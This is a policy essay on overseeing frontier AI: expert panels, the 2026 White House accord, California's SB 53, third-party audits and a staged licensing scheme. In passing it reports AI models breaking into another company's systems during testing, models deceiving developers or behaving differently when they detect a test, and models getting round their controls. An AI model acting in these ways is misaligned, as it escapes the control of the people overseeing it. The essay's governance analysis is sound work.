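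The AI Board mostly helps national authorities apply the Act consistently, and it advises the Commission, the EU's executive. If the scientific panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and identify a contact at the company. The Commission then informs the Board and may demand documents or evaluate the model.

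The Commission decides whether to act on an alert, but one is harder to ignore than a general report because it names a model and gives officials a reason to investigate it. If the panel lacks information it needs, it can make a reasoned request for the Commission to obtain it from the company. The panel must first notice a possible problem, though, and most of what its members know about an unreleased model will come from what its developer chooses to publish.

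The UN General Assembly created its AI panel in August 2025 to summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects once a year, excluding military uses. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, much like those of the UN's climate panel. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, which makes it hard for one country or company to dominate the panel. Governments without AI laboratories may therefore trust it more than they trust American or Chinese officials. But the panel cannot inspect models, and the United States, which has the most frontier developers, voted against the list of members in February 2026.

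Britain's AI Council published a roadmap in January 2021 with 16 recommendations, the main one being a national AI strategy. The government published one that September. The council appears to have influenced this decision, although ministers were already spending money on AI and may have wanted a strategy anyway. The government closed the council in 2023, around the time it set up a taskforce on frontier models with £100 million and its own technical staff. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests models itself, so officials depend much less on what companies choose to tell a committee.

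### What became of earlier American bodies

The Biden administration's closest equivalent to the Force was the AI Safety and Security Board, which lasted less than a year. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to set it up. The department announced 22 members in April 2024, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. In November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that suggested what AI developers, cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure should each do to keep essential services safe.

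Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees without having to show that the board had done a bad job. The decision also removed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. A committee that depends on the executive can therefore lose its members before it finishes its work.

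The science council also exists by presidential order, and presidents since the first George Bush have repeatedly remade it. Under Biden it produced a report on AI in scientific research, described in GovCIO's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research*. Trump re-created the council with a new mandate in January 2025, according to The Quantum Insider's *President Revamps Science Advisory Council With Focus on Quantum, Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). Its members and priorities changed with the president.

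Congress can make a committee more durable by writing it into law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, part of the annual defence act, does this for a Pentagon steering committee on the future of AI, naming the two officials who must chair it and listing its responsibilities. But a committee set up by law may still be passed over. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee also exists by law, under *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, yet the Force took its questions to the science council. Congress has not always acted on its own advice, either. A bipartisan House task force made 89 recommendations in a December 2024 report (House Science Committee, 2026), but two years later the country still had no comprehensive AI law.

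Even an established committee is vulnerable if an official controls its membership. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the panel that advises the government on vaccines. Federal law ties insurance coverage to the panel's advice, which gives that advice unusual weight and may have made control of the panel's seats more tempting.

The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory basis, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised it for lacking a strategy authorised by Congress. Trump announced it on a Sunday and it met officially eleven days later, whereas a bill might have taken years. Forgoing a statute for the sake of speed is reasonable for a four-month study, but it is a poor choice for an incident-reporting system, which companies have to trust and use for years.

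### When expert advice changes decisions

The best evidence on how much advisory committees matter comes from medicines, because FDA panels vote and researchers can compare the votes with the agency's decisions. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval et al., 2023) covers meetings between 2010 and 2021. The agency's action matched the vote 88 per cent of the time. It approved 97 per cent of the drugs and new uses that panels supported, but also about a third of those they opposed.

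An earlier study by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), covering 2008 to 2015, found that the agency disagreed with its advisers in 22 per cent of cases and was usually the stricter of the two when it did. This seems to contradict the later result, but timing may explain part of the difference. The agency can refuse a drug at first and approve it after the company submits more data, so a study that follows drugs for longer will find more agreement after favourable votes.

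Neither figure measures influence. The panel and the agency's scientists look at the same trial data, so they would often agree even if the agency ignored the panel. Disagreements show more about what a vote can do. In November 2020 no member of a panel voted to accept the one favourable large trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, as primary evidence that it worked. The FDA approved the drug anyway the following June. Three of the panel's members resigned and Congress investigated. The panel's public vote did not stop the approval, but it gave critics a clear objection to cite.

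Lawmakers can go further and require the government to respond to a committee's advice. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent committee recommends limits on the country's emissions and reports on progress every year. The government must respond to the progress reports and publish its reasons if it sets a limit different from the one recommended. Governments have broadly followed the committee's advice on the first six limits, although several have been slow to adopt the policies needed to meet them. A duty to explain seems to be more effective when the advice concerns a single number than when it concerns a long programme of work.

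The Force has few of these features. Its questions are broad, it does not vote in public, and no decision about a particular model depends on its answer. Its advice would be easier to use, and ignoring it would be more embarrassing, if it were asked a narrower question, such as whether a certain model should go on sale.

### Companies as members

The argument for giving AI companies seats is that their staff know things nobody else does, such as how their unreleased models behave. A committee without them might recommend a test that engineers know is useless. The argument against is that company staff would be helping to write rules for their own employers.

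Research on the FDA suggests that the kind of financial tie an adviser has matters. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed votes by almost 1,400 panel members between 1997 and 2011. The average member had about a 52 per cent chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review. The chance was 63 per cent for members with financial ties only to that company, and 84 per cent for those who sat on its advisory board and no competitor's. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. These are correlations, and companies may recruit experts who already like their products.

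Bias in individual members does not always change the result. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 FDA drug meetings and found that excluding members with conflicts of interest would have made the votes less favourable to the drugs but would not have reversed any of them. Those panels had enough independent experts to outvote the others. An AI committee that gets most of its technical knowledge from the laboratories would not have this protection.

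The head of an AI laboratory who sits on an advisory committee is like an FDA committee member with ties to a single company, but has far more money at stake. Rivalry between laboratories might help when the committee discusses one company's model, because competitors have a reason to point out its faults. It helps much less when the committee discusses a rule that would cost all of them money.

The council may have up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). Trump's appointees in March 2026 included Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, both of whom later signed the accord. If they take part in the council's study, they will assess the control and accountability of models that their companies build or supply chips for.

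Clayton favours working closely with industry, and has cited finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve developed risk models with the firms they oversaw. The precedent is less encouraging than he suggests. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme that let large investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses. Five joined, including Bear Stearns, which had to be rescued in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt that September. The SEC's chairman then closed the programme, saying that voluntary regulation did not work. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, nevertheless includes industry self-regulation among his priorities for the Force, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

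A committee can use what companies know without letting them vote on its conclusions. The EU keeps employees of AI providers off its scientific panel and gives industry representatives seats in a separate advisory forum, alongside academics and civil society groups. The American council could similarly take evidence from Huang and Zuckerberg and leave other members to write the findings on model control.

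## Implementation deadlines, published safety frameworks and outside audits

Although the Super Intelligence Force cannot give orders to AI companies, its leaders and six companies agreed on 3 December 2026 to deadlines for safety promises that the companies had made in September. Deadlines are useful because anyone can see when a company misses one, but a deadline alone does not turn a promise into a duty that an outsider can check.

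### How a promise becomes a duty

Suppose an AI company promises that its models will not break into other people's computers during tests. Somebody has to turn this promise into a standard, perhaps that every test environment blocks outgoing internet traffic and that an engineer stops any model that gets out within ten minutes. The company has to keep evidence, such as network logs and a record of every alarm. An outside auditor picks fifty tests at random, reads the logs and stages a few fake escapes to see whether anyone responds. The findings go to someone who can act on them, such as the company's directors or a regulator, and a bad result has a consequence, such as a fine or a halt to testing.

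Standards, audits, reporting to the regulator and penalties depend on one another, and a gap in any of them makes the others less effective. Without a standard to audit against, the auditor can only offer an opinion. A regulator with the power to impose heavy fines will not know when to use it if it never sees the audit findings.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, already negotiates checkable promises with companies and can require them to accept conditions. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to a former committee official writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official applied the same tests to the AI companies' September promises and concluded that the promises left all the work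 of meeting them to others.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
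- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Large companies already oversee their finances in much this way. Staff follow spending rules, internal auditors check that they do, an outside firm examines the accounts, and a committee of directors hears from all of them. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* states the principle that managers should not be the only people who judge whether their own controls work.

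The accord has the people for such a system but few of the rules. It sets no technical standards for audits, names no auditors, puts no federal agency in charge and carries no penalties, according to the National Law Review. Companies do not have to publish their audit results either, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. Kumari writes in *US AI accord* that companies could use different auditors and tests because the accord does not specify a single method. The text does not define "independent", so a company could argue that a firm it already pays for security advice qualifies.

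The former investment official also objects to the wording, because the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and nobody can prove that a company has broken a belief. This is a little harsh, since The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text's closing statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". But even with a firm commitment to "robust" controls, it is hard to prove a breach when nobody has decided what counts as robust.

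The official found the word "will" only in the companies' promise to meet regularly and establish standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. These concerns are reasonable, because six companies that write a safety standard together could make it easy for themselves to meet, or so expensive that smaller rivals cannot meet it.

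### The dates agreed on 3 December

The table sets out what the companies agreed to do and what they left open. It follows the White House statement as quoted by CNA and, at greater length, by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). SpaceX appears among the six companies in December instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

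| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Its size, its powers and whom it answers to |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Who qualifies, what the auditor can see and when the first report is due |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | When the controls have to work |
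| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls | What the minimum is, and whether it is the same for all six |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | Whether it has to meet, and whether anyone outside learns what it concludes |

The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards. Unlike financial auditors, who work from existing accounting rules, these auditors will start with no agreed standards to audit against. One advantage of hiring them early is that an experienced auditor can tell a company which of its draft standards would be impossible to check. However, an auditor who helps write the standards may later be reluctant to find fault with them.

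The technical controls, the part that would stop a model, have no completion date. A company could announce on 31 December that its controls will be ready in 2029 and still have kept its promise.

The auditor's job has also changed, at least in the wording. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but in the December statement, the auditor monitors model safety. Monitoring requires continuous access to the models and far more staff than assessing controls, which takes a few visits a year and access to the company's records.

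Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that the December meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The meeting mainly strengthens the commitments on the auditor and the internal team, because a journalist can ask each company on 1 January for the auditor's name. A dated promise may also have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is a vice chair of the Force, can sue companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so when firms broke their own privacy policies. It is easier to prove that a company missed a date than that it did not believe what it said. The commission would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and a company could reply that the White House announced the dates.

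Deadlines carry more weight when a supervisor sets them. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. If a bank's answer is poor, the central bank can make it hold more capital or restrict its business. Under the accord, an AI company that misses the deadline for hiring an auditor faces no comparable consequence.

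### How well companies kept earlier promises

The accord resembles the safety commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023, although the former investment official considers the earlier commitments more detailed. Five of the accord's six signatories, all but xAI, made the 2023 commitments, so those are a reasonable test of what such promises achieve.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out that test in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments, which included testing models for dangers before release and protecting unreleased model weights from theft, into a detailed scoring rubric. They scored all 16 companies that had signed by 2024, using only what each company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The companies did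 worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A score of zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected. Companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, and a method that relies on public evidence cannot distinguish a company that was careless from one that did not disclose its precautions. The study is better evidence of how little outsiders could verify than of how badly companies behaved. This limit is a serious problem for a commitment that relies on public pressure, and the accord does nothing to solve it, since the audit results can stay private.

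Companies are better at keeping promises to publish something by a set date. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. In these documents, a developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Four more companies signed later, and by March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The 12 included xAI, which had published a draft and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline and published in August. Nobody penalised xAI, but critics could point to a specific deadline it had missed.

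A company can weaken its safety framework after publishing it. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, accuses all three leading developers of weakening or sidestepping their own safety promises over the past two years. Revising a framework can be justified, because some early requirements turn out to be useless. But a company under commercial pressure will also be tempted to call an expensive requirement useless, and under a voluntary scheme nobody outside the company has the authority to overrule it.

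### Safety frameworks under California's SB 53

California has turned the voluntary framework into a legal duty. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. The framework must describe, among other things:

- how the developer decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does to reduce that risk;
- how it uses outside experts to assess the danger and the safeguards;
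- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. It reports risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally in a summary every three months. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

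Unlike the accord, SB 53 specifies who receives some of the evidence and sets a consequence for breaking the rules. But developers still write their own standards. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

Companies have a legal incentive to keep their frameworks vague. A company that promises to run a named test and delay any model that scores above 20 per cent takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate safeguards", because a court could more easily recognise a breach of the specific promise. The vaguer company may, however, face more criticism from customers and journalists. Companies can also black out parts of a framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security,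 but they must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

The law follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting that approach into practice by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors. They argue that SB 53 eases the dilemma of regulating too early or too late, because it makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. The state has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones. Singer and his co-authors expect these early choices to shape the state's risk management for years.

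Singer and colleagues regard the law as a critical first step, but conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government is told enough about serious incidents. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the outcome. All three people finished their work on the report before moving, but the moves show how small a pool of experts any independent auditor would have to recruit from.

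ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the state can question the documents it receives, but SB 53 does not provide for inspectors to check whether they are true. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), which scored the law's text against ten principles such as safety and accountability, found only partial or vague alignment.

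The law may bring in fewer whistleblower tips than its supporters hoped. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is protected. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected law-breaking but not necessarily those who report something dangerous but legal.

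Incident reporting has a similar gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a loss of control or the theft of model weights qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody appears to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so the break-in would not count as a loss of control under this definition. It might still qualify under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk. An office meant to learn from near misses may therefore never hear about some of the most informative ones.

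California's fines are small for companies of this size. The law's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest fine for one violation is no more than 0.2 per cent of a covered company's yearly sales. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. A company covered by California's law may worry more about the lawsuit and the publicity than about the fine.

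### Audit duties in Illinois and California

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required outside audits, but legislators left them out of its successor, SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

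On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by an independent third party from 2028. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* calls this the first requirement of its kind and says it applies to any such developer whose models are accessible to people in Illinois. A company would have to withdraw from the state to avoid it. OpenAI endorsed the bill and, on the day the Illinois House passed it unanimously, released a governance framework designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

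Many of the companies that promised outside audits in the accord will therefore be required by law to have them about a year after their first deadlines. Illinois could learn from the companies' experience under the accord if they share it. For example, if the first auditors find that they need certain logs to do their job, the state could require those logs in 2028.

Crowell & Moring report that California enacted laws in the autumn of 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. SB 813 covers private organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 covers the registration of auditors. Under the 2025 draft of AB 1405, auditors would enrol with a state agency, and members of the public could report them for misconduct. Under the 2025 draft of SB 813, the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have a defence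 if someone sued it over an injury.

That legal shield was the most controversial idea in the drafts. Its supporters wanted to give companies a reason to volunteer for scrutiny, since a state with few AI engineers might find that easier than forcing companies to accept it. But a company that can choose its certifier, and gains protection from lawsuits by passing, has a strong incentive to choose the least demanding one.

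With a public register, a company's directors and customers can look up who the auditors are, and people have somewhere to complain about a bad one. Registration is not evidence that an auditor can detect a dangerous model unless the state also tests the auditors' work.

### What financial auditing suggests

Financial auditors have had more than a century to work out who should audit whom, and they learned much of what they know from failures. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. If Andersen upset Enron's managers, it risked losing both the audit and the other work.

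Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Listed companies still pay for their own audits, but independent directors, not managers, now hire the auditor and set the fee. The Act bans audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also created a board that inspects the firms. The table compares that system with the accord and SB 53.

| | White House accord | California SB 53 | Accounts of a US listed company |
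|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Each company, perhaps jointly later | Each developer, in its framework | An accounting standards board |
| Outside check | An auditor whom the company hires | None required | An audit firm that independent directors hire |
| Who sees the findings | A committee of the board | The public sees frameworks; the state gets risk summaries and incident reports | Investors and the financial regulator |
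| Who checks the auditor | Nobody | Not applicable | A board that inspects audit firms |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines, and prison for executives who knowingly certify false accounts |

The board committee is the accord's closest parallel to the financial system, but under the text it receives the auditor's reports while managers hire the auditor. Letting the committee hire the auditor instead would cost a company nothing. The committee would also need directors who understand the subject, since a retired banker may not know which questions to ask about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

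Even this might not be enough, because the company would still be paying the auditor. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, in western India, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers randomly assigned auditors to one group of plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely than those under the old system, and the plants cut their pollution.

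The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of who paid the auditors from the effect of the repeat measurements. It also dealt with pollution, which has a legal limit and can be measured with a device, while AI auditors have no such limit or device for most of the risks in the accord. A government could still charge developers a fee and assign the auditors itself, and the scheme would be cheap to run because there are so few frontier developers.

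Some AI evaluators already try to avoid the conflict. METR has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. This removes the financial pressure, but a developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can still decline to provide its next model. A legal right of access would prevent that, but neither the accord nor SB 53 gives outside auditors such a right.

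Access also determines what an auditor can find. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model questions and read the answers. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal workings, which lets the auditor mount stronger attacks and retrain the model to expose hidden capabilities. Outside-the-box access includes training data, code, internal test results and staff. An auditor judging whether a company's controls work most needs outside-the-box access, because questioning the model would reveal almost nothing about whether an alarm went off or who responded to it.

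Companies reasonably worry about white-box access, because each additional person who can reach the weights is another person from whom a spy could steal them. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and computers, but they then depend on the company to show them the right model and the complete logs. Similar dependence undermined the audits of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 when it emerged that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had relied for years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without confirming the balance directly with the bank that supposedly held the money. An AI auditor could get outside confirmation by comparing a developer's account of a training run with records from the cloud company that supplied the chips.

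Agreed standards are the scarcest part of the system. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, lets a certifier confirm that a company has sensible procedures for managing AI, much as other standards do for quality control in factories. A company can follow them and still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen. No comparable standard specifies how many failed attempts to misuse a model an auditor needs to see before calling its safeguards adequate.

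It is also unclear who will do the work. ARI says there is no private market for independent assurance yet, and wants the government to provide assurance until one develops. If ARI is right, the accord's signatories gave themselves four weeks to hire from a profession that is still forming. They could hire large accountancy and security firms, which know how to audit but have less experience of frontier models, or small research groups, which know the models but have few staff. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

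Inspections matter even in a mature profession. The American board that oversees audit firms found that in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, even though these auditors had detailed rules and long training and knew their work might be checked. The board tends to pick difficult audits, so the rate across all companies was probably lower.

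The first AI auditors will be most reliable on questions with definite answers, such as whether a test environment was really cut off from the internet, whether staff responded to alarms, and whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework. Such checks might have caught the mistake in Meta's test set-up that gave its model internet access. Nobody yet knows how to support a broader certification that a model is safe.

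## How a staged licence would work

Unlike an auditor, a licensing authority cannot leave the question open when it is unsure whether a model is safe, because the developer has to wait for its decision. A staged licence splits that decision into several smaller ones, each with its own evidence. The Sanders–Casar bill is a simple version. It would require one authorisation to develop the most advanced models and another to deploy each of them.

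Three published proposals go into more detail. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for approving new aircraft designs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a gradual path on which companies at first only tell the government about a training run and later need its permission. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief from a campaign group, proposes separate licences for training, computing power and applications. None of them has a separate gate for every step from a model's first plan to its withdrawal, so the design below combines them and fills the gaps.

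### Six gates from plan to withdrawal

The proposals set no deadlines for the regulator's decisions, so the time limits in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the gates would fit together.

| Gate | What the developer submits | What the regulator tests | Possible decisions | Time limit (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice of a training run | Planned compute, dates, location and any unusual design features | Whether the project is large or novel enough to need a licence | No licence needed; full review | 14 days |
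| 2. Permission to train | Full design, forecasts of the model's abilities, safety measures and security plans | Whether the forecasts are credible and the protections already work | Permit; permit with conditions; refuse | 45 days |
| 3. Internal use | Test results for the finished model and a list of the staff and systems that will use it | Whether the model could get round its controls, and whether staff could steal or misuse it | Permit; permit for named tasks; confine to an isolated test environment | 14 days |
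| 4. Limited release | A safety case for a stated group of users | A sample of the developer's tests, plus secret tests of its own | Approve; approve for fewer users; demand more tests; refuse | 45 days |
| 5. General release | An updated safety case and incident records from the limited release | Whether the safeguards worked with real users | Approve; extend the limited release; refuse | 30 days |
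| 6. Renewal or withdrawal | A yearly report, new test results and incident records | Whether changes or new tools have made the model more dangerous | Renew; add conditions; suspend; revoke | 30 days, or immediately in an emergency |

The first gate only decides which projects need a full review. Under *Certified Safe*, a developer reports how much compute it plans to use, and normally only projects above 10^26 FLOP go on to that review. The regulator can also call in a smaller project with an unusual design, since a new method may produce more capability than its compute suggests. Most projects would need no licence, so a project could safely go ahead if the regulator missed the deadline to respond. If the same rule applied at later gates, an overworked regulator would approve dangerous models by accident. When the regulator misses a deadline at those gates, the developer should instead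 be able to ask a court to order a decision.

To get permission to train, the developer has to forecast what its model will be able to do. Developers save intermediate versions of a model during training, known as checkpoints, and can test each one. Suppose a developer forecasts that its model will solve 20 per cent of a set of hacking problems a third of the way through training, 35 per cent at two-thirds and 45 per cent at the end, give or take 5 points each. If the model solves 40 per cent at the first checkpoint, the developer has to revise its later forecasts, even if nobody can explain the result, and a board of officials and independent experts can demand the stronger security that a more capable model needs. If the model already matches the best in the world with most of its training still to come, the board can pause the run. Developers have good reason to forecast accurately, because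 forecasting too low risks a pause and forecasting too high means paying for security they did not need.

None of the three proposals has a separate gate for internal use. *Certified Safe* treats internal use as one kind of deployment, with its own requirements. A separate gate makes sense because staff may start using a model long before the safety case for customers is ready. Anderljung and colleagues note that a company might never release some models and instead sell what they help it invent. The regulator would also look for different dangers at this gate. A model that writes code for its developer may have access to the company's security systems, but it matters less whether the model would give a teenager bad medical advice.

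For a limited release, the developer might ask to serve 200 vetted companies through its own servers. *Certified Safe* would give the regulator full access to the model, including its weights, so it could repeat some of the developer's tests without announcing which ones in advance. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could retrain it and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release that the requirement did not cover. The regulator would then issue a "model deployment card" listing the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal.

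During the limited release, real customers use the model in ways nobody planned, which gives the regulator evidence that no laboratory test can provide when it decides on the fifth gate. This evidence is better for assessing accidents than misuse, because companies that passed a background check are unlikely to try to build a pathogen, and their good behaviour reveals little about what criminals would do with the same model.

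*Certified Safe* relies on repeated tests, incident reports and inspections rather than regular renewal, and the regulator can fine the developer or suspend or revoke its certificate. The argument for yearly renewal is that new software built around a model can make it more capable even if the model itself doesn't change, and the regulator should not have to wait for an incident to find out. A developer could let the licence lapse for an old model that few people use.

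### Where the three designs disagree

The three designs differ most over how early the government can stop a project and how much the developer has to prove.

| | *Certified Safe* | Belfield | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First duty | Report planned compute | Notify the government before a frontier training run | Get a licence to run a data centre above 10^17 operations per second |
| Permission to train | Required above 10^26 FLOP | Not at first; perhaps later | Required above 10^25 FLOP |
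| What the developer must show | That the model meets each requirement on an agreed list | Nothing at first; later, that the training run is acceptably safe | A plan to reduce risks, a safety case and no prohibited capabilities |
| Release | Approval for stated uses | Developers share test results; authorisation may follow later | No separate release licence, but a licence for applications built on a model |

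ControlAI's scheme starts earliest, at the data centre. Its threshold of 10^17 operations per second is low. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports only from computing clusters a thousand times faster. About 100 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second would reach ControlAI's threshold. They would cost $3 million at $30,000 each, the price of a leading AI chip in 2023. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, they would take about eight years to perform the 10^25 operations at which ControlAI would require a training licence. Most operators near the data-centre threshold could not train such a model alone, although a developer might try to split a training run among several of them.

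ControlAI's training licence uses the same threshold as the EU's top tier, so in May 2026 it would have covered about six times as many models as the training licence in *Certified Safe*.

Belfield starts with notification, which a small agency can handle while it learns, although a dangerous training run could still go ahead in the meantime. Salvador also allows for a gradual start, but it begins with approval before release and adds permission to train when theft becomes a greater threat. A government with few engineers could reasonably begin with notification if the law already let it require permission later. Otherwise it would need a new law when it was already worried about a particular training run.

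All three designs eventually put the burden of proof on the developer, though Belfield's does not at the notification stage. They differ over what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under *Certified Safe*, the regulator is mainly responsible for listing the requirements. A developer that met them all would have a strong case for approval even if nobody had thought of the most important danger, although the board also considers the model as a whole before it decides. In Belfield's later stages, a run would go ahead only if the regulator was confident it was safe enough, so gaps in knowledge would count against the developer.

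ControlAI proposes the heaviest burden on developers. Its proposal would prohibit anyone from developing a system without a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities. It would also ban some systems regardless of the evidence, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI. Read literally, the ban on AI that improves other AI would cover distillation.

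### Safety cases as licence evidence

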